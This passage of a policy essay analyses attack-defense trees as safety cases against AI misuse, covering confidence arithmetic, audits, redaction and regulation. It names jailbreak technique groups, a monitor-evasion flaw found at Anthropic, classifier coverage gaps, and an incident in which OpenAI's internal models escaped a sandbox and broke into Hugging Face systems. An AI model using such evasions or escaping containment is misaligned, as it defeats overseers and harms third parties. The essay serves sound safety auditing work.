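    - Goal 7: Path B takes more than 50 hours. Solution: tests of the identity checks, adjusted by experts for illegal methods.
  - Strategy: Argue that the test results apply to real use.
    - Goal 8: The red team is at least as skilled and motivated as a novice attacker. Solution: hiring and payment records.
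    - Goal 9: The safeguards are running as tested. Solution: daily automatic checks.

*PLACIDUS* (2024) calls a case deductive if each goal must be true whenever the goals under it are true. This fragment formally meets that definition, but only because of Goal 2. Without it, the other supporting goals could all be true and a novice could still get the answer in two hours by a path that isn't in the tree. Goal 2 is also the only goal without a solution. A developer could attach the results of a search for new paths, but these would make the goal more credible without proving it.

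### What the tree can be used for

The fragment uses the tree to organize the argument. The tree determines which claims the developer needs and how they combine, and it lets reviewers object to a specific part of the argument. This use has the fewest conditions because it works even if nobody trusts the numbers on the leaves.

The tree can also supply a number, here the 55 hours under Goal 3. Anyone can repeat the arithmetic, but its accuracy depends on the measurements and on the assumption that the steps don't overlap. The number describes the safeguards, so the developer still needs the uplift model to make a claim about deaths or damage.

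A more ambitious use is to present the tree itself as evidence. Nigam and colleagues come close to this in their work on cars. They start with a safety case that has a belief of 0.70, a disbelief of 0.20 and an uncertainty of 0.10. If an attack-defense tree shows that the security risk is acceptable, belief rises to 0.90. If it shows that the risk is unacceptable, disbelief rises to about 0.7, and if nobody has done a security analysis, uncertainty rises to 0.70. The size of these changes depends on a weight the analyst chooses, here 2. With a weight of 9, the same tree would raise belief to 0.97. Nigam and colleagues offer their formula for these changes only as a simple illustration.

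The method sensibly treats one working attack path as enough to refute a claim that every path fails. A tree that shows no easy attack is harder to interpret, because it is evidence of safety only if the people who drew it would have found an easy attack had one existed. The useful evidence is therefore the record of how they searched, including who took part, how long they spent and what outsiders later added. Without that record, the diagram shows only the attacks that the developer's own analysts thought of.

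### Experience from security engineering

Security engineers already write similar arguments, called security assurance cases. *Security Assurance Cases* (Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato, 2020) reviewed 51 papers and found 26 approaches to building one. Eight of the papers started the argument from an analysis of threats, vulnerabilities, assets or risks, which was the most common way to organize it. A safety case against misuse that is organized around an attack-defense tree would follow this established pattern. Some of the papers also cite the threat analysis as evidence, which raises the same question of how thoroughly anyone looked for threats.

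Researchers have apparently found it easier to design arguments than to support them. Only four of the 26 approaches in the review concentrate on evidence. Another 16 cover the whole case, but five of those include no examples of evidence. Fewer than a quarter of the papers had an author from industry, and Mohamad and colleagues concluded that practitioners still had little concrete help with building and maintaining a case.

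Carmakers have had to go further, because the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 requires them to produce cybersecurity arguments for their vehicles. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (Mohamad, 2023) presents a method for this called CASCADE (unrelated to the jailbreak study of the same name). The method starts from a list of assets, or things worth protecting, and builds checks on the quality of the argument into the case. Mohamad and his colleagues tried it on a headlamp example from the standard, and security experts at a large carmaker judged that it would fit the company's way of working. Their judgment doesn't show that the method made cars harder to attack.

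When two researchers separately matched the standard's requirements to parts of the method, they agreed on 71% and settled the rest by discussion. This suggests that people can disagree about which part of an argument meets which requirement, even with a written standard. No comparable standard exists for misuse of AI models.

Another of Mohamad's studies found that companies mostly leave security evidence to individual teams, with no company-wide system, and that the difficulties are more organizational than technical. An AI developer could easily have the same problem, since one team might train the model to refuse harmful requests, another run the classifiers and a third handle banned accounts. If each leaf of the tree named the team responsible for its evidence, the developer would at least know whom to ask when a safeguard changed.

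### Accidents and attackers

Safety cases were first developed to deal with accidents, and many of their methods assume that failures happen more or less at random. Engineers use fault trees, which Broccia and colleagues date to 1960, to work out which combinations of faults lead to an accident. Fault trees look much like attack trees, but numbers that make sense in a fault tree can be badly wrong when someone is causing the failures deliberately.

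In the airbag example from Nigam and colleagues, the car opens the airbag only when a crash sensor and a gyroscope both report a crash. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each independently gives a false report in one hour out of 10,000. Both will do so in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But the second sensor adds very little protection against an attacker who can send false messages inside the car, because the attacker can fake both reports at once or tamper with the part that compares them.

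Average performance is also a poor guide when someone is attacking a safeguard. Suppose the safeguard blocks 99 out of 100 ways of phrasing a request. If users picked a phrasing at random, 1% would succeed. Someone who tries the phrasings one after another will find the gap after about 50 attempts on average, and can then use it every time until the developer patches it. A safety case against misuse therefore needs evidence from people who tried to find such gaps. Years without an incident would also be weaker evidence for a safeguard than for a bridge, because attackers change their methods, while the forces on a bridge mostly stay the same.

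Finally, attackers may read the safety case. A detailed tree that gives hours for each leaf would show them where to start, so a developer may have to keep parts of it confidential, which would make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that engineers have traditionally kept safety cases and security cases separate. A misuse case combines the two, with a claim about safety at the top and mostly security arguments underneath.

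### Defeaters and confidence

Even a well-organized case leaves the reader wondering how much to believe it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied this question using an argument that a model is unable to help much with cyberattacks. Much of their method consists of looking for defeaters, which they divide into three types. Each could apply to the 50-hour claim:

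- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim directly. An outsider gets a forbidden answer in 20 hours.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. The red teamers were paid by the hour and didn't try very hard.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the evidence to the claim. The measurements are right, but the 45-hour disguise from the earlier example gets past both the refusal training and the classifier. Path A then takes exactly 50 hours, and the claim is false.

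The developer could deal with the last one by testing the refusal training and the classifier together, as Clymer and colleagues propose, instead of adding their times.

In Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett and colleagues apply, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it targets and every claim above it unsupported. The developer must refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or explicitly accept the remaining risk. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a case with a table of defeaters, some still open. One is that tools, memory and accumulated context might give a model a capacity for stealth that it lacked in testing. The table marks this defeater as "open, acknowledged" and rates it high. The paper argues that open defeaters don't mean the case will fail, partly because the case relies on several kinds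 of safeguard. That seems reasonable as long as the developer explains which safeguard covers which defeater.

Barrett and colleagues also tried to calculate confidence as a single number for a small part of the argument, the claim that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. The claim depends on seven components, all of which must hold. They assigned each component a made-up but not very low confidence, and multiplying these values gave 20% confidence in the claim. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each component, gave zero. To be 95% confident in this one claim, a reader would have to be about 99.3% confident in each component.

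By the same arithmetic, 95% confidence in each of the 20 pieces of evidence in the misuse example by Clymer and colleagues would leave only 36% confidence in the whole case, if all 20 were necessary and independent. The method also penalizes thoroughness, since every added claim lowers the total, even one added to make a hidden assumption explicit. Multiplying confidences assumes independence, but adding up the doubts gives a valid lower limit on confidence without that assumption, for the same reason that the invented tree's 15% was a valid upper limit. This differs from Barrett and colleagues, who say that both methods assume independence.

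Barrett and colleagues had no good source for the individual numbers either. They had 50 copies of a small language model play experts and estimate how likely each of eight defeaters was to hold. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The estimates barely changed when they repeated the exercise, which they count as an advantage, but copies of one model can also repeat the same mistake consistently. Of 19 safety case practitioners in a study they cite, 13 had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and one had a positive view. The inventors of Assurance 2.0 recommend using the numbers only for comparisons, such as deciding which part of a case most needs work.

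A tree can help with this in one respect, because the developer only has to show that one step on path A fails. The developer can therefore offer two separate arguments, such as that users can't pass the classifier and that they can't regain access after a ban. If a reader is 80% confident in each argument and the doubts are unrelated, the reader should be 96% confident that at least one is right. But the doubts may well be related if both arguments rely on the same red team.

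Confidence in a claim is also different from a probability inside the claim. Barrett and colleagues compare the difference to a weather forecast, where someone can ask both how likely rain is and how often the forecaster is right. A reader of the invented tree might be 95% confident that a user's chance of success is below 15%, but only 50% confident that it is below 8.8%. A developer that reports only the confidence or only the probability should make clear which it is, since neither can replace the other.

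### Hazard analysis before deployment

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, argue that AI researchers borrowed the name and diagrams of safety cases but left out much of the work that normally comes before a safety case. In other industries, engineers identify hazards (possible sources of harm) when they start designing a system. They eliminate the hazards they can, reduce the remaining risks, and record their decisions until the system goes out of use. The safety case then explains why those decisions made the system safe.

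AI safety cases mostly begin with a finished model and argue that tests found nothing unacceptable. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, with not crashing in tests only one part of the argument. Their example in GSN covers two hazards: a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction and a model that hides its real aims. Each hazard has separate arguments about development, deployment and the period afterwards.

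The criticism applies fairly well to the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, because they start with a model that is already dangerous and ask whether its safeguards are enough. However, the developer in their case keeps testing after release and must respond when the risk rises.

Drawing a tree could answer part of this criticism. Working back from a harmful event to its possible causes is a kind of hazard analysis, and an analyst can do it before the model is trained. Both paths in the invented tree end with the model giving the answer, so keeping the necessary knowledge out of the model would block both, along with any undrawn path that depends on the model's answer. Feakins and colleagues doubt that a developer can remove such knowledge completely, given the scale of the training data, but even partial removal would affect all of these paths. A developer that draws the tree a week before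 release will probably take the model's knowledge for granted and consider only the safeguards around it.

The tree could also help a developer apply a principle from UK safety law, that a company must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". The company can stop only when further improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. In the earlier example about buying defenses, a developer that has already spent 5 on identity checks can spend another 10 on a stronger classifier and raise the attacker's time from 55 to 100 hours. The tree shows that the extra spending would add 45 hours, but somebody still has to decide whether that is worth 10.

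But a tree starts with a harmful event that somebody has already chosen. It doesn't help a developer notice a hazard that nobody has built a tree for, or decide who should have a say in which hazards count. For that, the developer would need the broader process that Feakins and colleagues describe, with a tree for each serious misuse hazard that process finds.

### Motivated reasoning

A developer usually writes a safety case because it wants to release the model. Barrett and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and warn that it can distort the evidence as well as the argument. For example, a team that expects its model to be harmless may choose tests that are unlikely to bring out a dangerous ability. Feakins and colleagues discuss a similar objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases makes people reason worse and that developers should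 concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case is supposed to involve collecting evidence throughout development. In their view, Greenblatt's objection applies to "paper safety", where a company writes the document to confirm a decision it has already made.

Barrett and colleagues accept that developers will be biased, so they propose a process like a trial, in which the developer argues as strongly as it can that the model is safe and challengers try to find flaws. The team challenges its own work first, followed by colleagues who weren't involved and then outsiders. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defense system, which found that the system could launch a missile by accident. One of the people involved partly credited the finding to the reviewers' lack of a strong bias toward confirming that the system was safe.

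The comparison with a court is less reassuring than it sounds, because a prosecutor doesn't work for the defendant and neither side decides the verdict. An AI developer often pays its challengers, controls what they can see and then decides whether to release the model. If the developer has a year and full access while its challengers have two weeks and a summary, the two sides' biases are unlikely to cancel out.

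A tree would suit this division of work because whoever draws it is looking for ways to make the attack succeed. The challengers could draw the tree, and the developer could write the claims that each path would fail. The people who want the model released would then no longer decide when the list of attacks is long enough. To give the challengers a reason to keep looking, the developer should pay them for each new path that works rather than for a finished diagram.

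## What an auditor could check and what companies publish now

Outsiders can challenge an argument only if the developer shows it to them. As of December 5, 2026, no AI developer appears to have published an attack-defense tree for misuse or an equivalent list of attack paths. One could have gone unnoticed, since developers now publish safety documents of nearly 200 pages.

The closest published list covers ways an AI model could commit sabotage, rather than ways people could misuse one. It appears in a 53-page report on Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic released in February 2026. According to SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026), the report lists eight pathways to sabotage. In an attack-defense tree, these would be eight children of an OR node. A list of misuse pathways would be more sensitive, because people who want to misuse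 a model could use it.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic published its latest Risk Report on August 14, 2026, covering the period up to July 15. It deals with misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that speeds up AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its argument about misalignment is fairly formal, more so than its argument about weapons.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic rates the weapons risk as low but acts as though its models have crossed the first capability threshold for such weapons. Anthropic is therefore making a safeguards argument, in which the low rating depends on measures such as the classifiers that block requests about biological weapons.

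The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025, but the classifiers didn't cover contractors' chats until April 2026, eleven months later. The number of chats doesn't show how many were harmful, if any were. But the gap closely resembles path B of the invented tree, the account exempt from the safeguards. A red team working from ordinary accounts could have tested the classifiers for the whole eleven months without noticing the gap.

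To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the gap itself. Outsiders have examined other parts of its reports more closely than the part about weapons. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed the section of the February 2026 Risk Report on automated research. It published one review of the text it received and another that anticipated changes it expected Anthropic to make in the public report. A challenger should affect a safety case in roughly this way, but the section concerned a different risk. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

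The public also sees only part of the evidence. The contents list of Anthropic's February report includes threat models, safeguards, evidence about jailbreaks, and an overall judgment of risk. One appendix is listed only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers can't tell what it was about.

### OpenAI's statements

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI expects it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment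 incidents. Because they are about training, a developer that followed them completely would still have to write a separate case about misuse.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes layers of protection against misuse, arranged by stage in a model's life. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. When its own staff use a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behavior closely. After public release, it adds protections against misuse and misalignment at scale and has procedures for responding to incidents.

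This arrangement suits a company that has to divide work among teams. An auditor would also want to know which attack each layer stops and whether the same disguise gets past several layers. A tree would put the same safeguards in the order an attacker meets them.

The question has become more pressing for OpenAI because it can no longer make an inability argument about hacking. In *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), OpenAI concludes that Astra meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore requires stronger safeguards for Astra.

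### A proposed audit

No published standard appears to describe how to audit a misuse tree. Existing guidance, such as the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, covers how to evaluate the safeguards themselves. The checks below are a proposal, based on the weaknesses in trees and their evidence that earlier sections describe.

The auditor would first ask who drew the tree, which reports and attack catalogs they used, how long they spent and why they stopped. The auditor could also compare early drafts with the final version. If a path was removed, somebody should be able to explain why.

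Every leaf should then point to a dated test of a named model version. The record should give the attackers' skill, the number of attempts and whether the hours include failures. Counting the tested leaves isn't enough. In the invented tree, suppose a red team has tested all three steps on path A but nobody has tested path B. Three of the four leaves have evidence, but the least time at the root, 30 hours, comes entirely from path B and has none. An auditor with little time should start with whichever leaf determines the root's value.

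Next, the auditor would check that the safeguards in use are the ones the red team tested, and that they cover everyone they should. To check coverage, the auditor could draw a random sample of requests from the logs and see whether the classifier checked each one. If the classifier is off for 1% of traffic, a sample of 300 requests has a 95% chance of including at least one unchecked request. If it is off for 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 requests for the same chance. Sampling separately from each type of account is better, because a general sample could easily miss a small group such as contractors or exempt customers. The logs may also leave a group out, so the auditor should compare them with billing or account records.

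The tree should show which weaknesses the safeguards share. For each AND node, the auditor should check whether anyone has tested the steps together and, if not, recalculate the root value without assuming the steps are independent. The auditor should also look for common causes of failure, such as the same team having trained two classifiers on the same examples.

An independent team should also look for new attack paths, ideally before seeing the tree, so that the tree doesn't influence where it looks. If the developer has claimed that every path takes more than 25 hours and the team finds one that takes 12, the claim is false, however well the developer did on the other checks. An auditor therefore shouldn't average the checks into a grade.

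Finally, the tree needs rules about when to revise it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests events that could trigger a new review of how a company uses AI internally, including large increases in capability, new tools, changes to monitoring, serious incidents and evidence that a control has failed. These would also work as triggers for revising a misuse tree, as would the discovery of misuse on a path missing from the tree and the release of a strong open-weight model. Many of these events are visible only inside the developer, so the auditor would also have to check that the developer reports them.

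### The access an auditor would need

An auditor could do little of this through an ordinary account:

| Check | What the auditor needs | Possible from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Who drew the tree, and how | Drafts and interviews with staff | Partly, by video call and shared documents |
| A dated test for each leaf | Red-team reports and transcripts | Yes, if the developer shares them |
| Safeguards in use match those tested | Live settings, logs and account records | Hardly |
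| Shared weaknesses | Permission to run safeguards separately and together | Partly |
| New paths | Accounts, and protection from bans and lawsuits | Mostly |
| Revisions | Records of changes and incidents | Only if the auditor trusts the developer's selection |

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research institute GovAI, propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get roughly the same access as employees and usually work in the company's offices. Evaluators would be able to test systems directly, question staff and read internal documents, including safety cases. The developer would grant further requests unless it gave the evaluators a specific reason for refusing. Charnock and colleagues focus mainly on risks from companies' internal use of AI, so applying their proposal to a misuse tree extends it beyond that focus.

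There have been two trials so far. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. The evaluator found that changing one setting made an agent's traffic look as if it came from somewhere else, so the monitors ignored it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Another bug left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. In both cases, as with the contractor chats, the safeguard didn't cover some of the traffic. Such gaps are hard to find by testing how well the safeguard works on the traffic it does cover.

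The other trial followed an incident in which OpenAI's internal models escaped from a sandbox and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. They couldn't question the model involved or get direct access to the infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

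Since then, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's has also promised ongoing access. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment because a company's systems change too quickly for an occasional visit to give lasting assurance. They also want evaluators to keep editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and accept no payment that depends on the findings. An audit of a tree would need care with the last condition, because paying a challenger for each new path encourages searching but also gives the challenger a reason to exaggerate weak paths. Somebody else should therefore judge whether a path works.

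Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers label evaluators' traffic so that staff can filter out false alarms. Labeling would spoil a live test of account bans, because the auditor wants to know whether staff notice and respond. For such tests, only a few senior people should know which accounts belong to the auditor.

Outside researchers who work without an invitation face more obstacles. AI Frontiers describes inconsistent channels for reporting jailbreaks, confidentiality agreements that stop researchers from publishing, and uncertainty about whether legal protections apply, since probing a model for harmful answers breaks the developer's rules. A researcher who knows of an attack path missing from the tree may therefore not report it. Charnock and colleagues propose a contractual safe harbor, a promise not to sue evaluators who stay within the agreed scope, but it would protect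 only people who have a contract.

Charnock and colleagues, citing *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), note that few organizations are qualified to do this work. Standards for auditors are also at an early stage. OpenAI has announced its support for a California bill on the subject.

### A fixed list of attacks

A much simpler approach is to skip the argument and give every model the same test. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which it published in July 2026 with its leaderboard, is a fixed list of attacks that a model should withstand. Timm and colleagues recommend some defenses, such as monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals as well as its inputs and outputs, but a developer can meet the standard with any defenses that work.

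The 67 techniques from the leaderboard tests fall into four groups:

- 23 ways of presenting the harmful request, such as hiding it in a gap in a fictional technical manual that the model is asked to complete
- 21 additions, such as a false claim of authority or invented examples of the model complying earlier
- 17 ways of transforming the text, such as encoding it or turning it into an image
- 6 follow-up messages, such as asking the model to argue against its own hesitation

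A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered version of these attacks reliably elicits detailed help with weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues chose a minimum standard because it is much easier to define than full security. They point out that a complete safety case requires deep risk modeling and stringent testing, whereas a minimum requires only defenses that other companies already use.

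| | Minimal Standard | Audited tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Mostly automated, with the same tools for every model | Skilled people inside the company for weeks, and again after major changes |
| Comparability | High, since every model faces the same attacks | Low, since each developer draws its own tree |
| Easiest way to game it | Train the safeguards on the listed techniques | Leave out a path |
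| What it can't detect | Adaptive attacks, stolen accounts, gaps in coverage, harm from permitted answers | Paths that neither the developer nor the auditor thought of |

The fixed list's greatest strength is that it lets people compare models, which is difficult with other measures of safeguards because they vary so much. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them between models. Anthropic has said that there is no agreed way to rate the severity of jailbreaks either, and has proposed its own scale. With FAR.AI's list, anyone can see that Grok 4.5 eliminated the biological jailbreaks that an expert had found in Grok 4.3, but had at least roughly as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains. Attack-defense trees would seldom allow such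 a comparison, even between models from the same company, unless the analysts kept the same structure.

Gaming the two approaches also affects security differently. A developer that trains its safeguards on the 67 techniques has at least made those techniques less useful to attackers. FAR.AI makes narrow preparation harder by rebuilding published jailbreaks instead of copying them, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* mentions that FAR.AI held some attacks back. A developer that omits a path from its tree gets a better result without improving security, and nobody else will know unless an auditor finds the path.

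But the fixed list covers only a small part of the invented tree. FAR.AI sent its attacks directly to the models as single messages, sometimes with scripted follow-ups. This tests the refusal training and the classifiers on path A, but not bans, exempt accounts or ways of splitting a project into harmless requests.

An auditor could sensibly start with the list. If a model fails, attackers can get past its safeguards with little effort using known methods, and the developer should fix that before anyone works for weeks on a tree. If it passes, the result becomes evidence for one part of path A. FAR.AI intends the standard to be used this way, treating failure as informative but refusing to treat success as a certificate. It also suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of buying a model, which would be difficult to do with trees because they vary so much.

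### What EU rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attacks, assess and reduce the serious risks they pose, and report serious incidents. They must show that they comply, either by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or in some other way.

Under the Code, a developer gives the European Commission a report on each of these models. The main misuse risks it must consider are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks. It must develop scenarios for each risk, model how the harm could occur, and describe its tests and safeguards. It must also justify why the remaining risk is acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The Code also generally requires independent external evaluators to take part in testing.

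OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit these rules and California's. It applies the same process to what the EU calls systemic risks and what California calls catastrophic ones, so a developer could probably use one tree for both. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes what the model can do or if new integrations increase the risk.

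None of these duties mentions an attack-defense tree. A tree would be a reasonable way to record the scenarios and show how harm could occur, and its revision rules could supply the conditions under which the justification lapses. The tree wouldn't be enough by itself, because the developer would still have to report test results and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer could also meet these duties in ordinary prose.

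Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk and restrict a model's availability. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It doesn't appear to have fined anyone over misuse documentation, so developers don't yet know how much detail it will require. If the Commission asked for the paths a developer had considered and its reasons for dismissing them, developers would have a strong incentive to draw something like an attack-defense tree.

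Illinois has come closer to requiring an audit. Charnock and colleagues cite SB 315, a 2026 law that requires large developers to hire a third party each year to check their compliance with it. Among other things, developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the protections against them. An auditor could confirm that a company complied with the law without looking for new attack paths.

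### Publishing a tree without helping attackers

To keep a detailed tree from guiding attackers, the developer could publish a summary, put the details in a confidential annex, or rely on an outside reviewer who sees everything. These options work best together because each leaves a problem that another can reduce.

A public summary could give the claim, the test dates, the number of leaves without evidence and the time outsiders spent looking for new paths. It could also include the top of the tree. Developers already tell the public that they use refusal training, classifiers and bans, so an attacker would learn little from seeing them in a diagram. Most of the danger is in publishing leaf values and descriptions of particular weaknesses. If developers hid the whole tree, outsiders couldn't notice that a branch was missing. But some branches are themselves sensitive, since an attacker might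 not know, for example, that exempt accounts exist.

The annex would hold the leaf values, the test records and any branches too sensitive to publish. FAR.AI handles its own findings similarly. It gave the companies an unredacted report before publication, and government bodies, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers can apply for that version. A developer could also publish a digital fingerprint of the annex, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. After an incident, a reviewer could then check whether the attack path was already in the tree or someone added it later.

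Confidentiality has legal limits. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a breach, and Charnock and colleagues warn that courts could also order AI developers to hand over internal documents. A company that expects this might write down fewer weaknesses, which would make the annex less useful to the auditor.

Without an outside reviewer, the public has to trust the developer's account of what is in the annex. Anthropic used an outside reviewer for its pilot risk report (Anthropic, 2025). It removed text that would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit, showed all of this text to METR and an internal team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. For the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave similar reasons for its redactions and planned to show the removed text to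 some external reviewers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what METR had seen in an earlier review, including five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tries to mark where its conclusions depend on evidence the public can't see.

The value of a review depends on its terms. OpenAI's agreement for the Hugging Face investigation allowed it to redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the engagement. Charnock and colleagues want a narrower right, under which a developer could remove sensitive details but not findings that merely look bad, and the evaluators would state whether any redaction affects their conclusions. For a tree, the reviewer could also recalculate the root from the unredacted leaves and publicly confirm that the least time an attack would take is above the claimed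 limit, without revealing which path is quickest.
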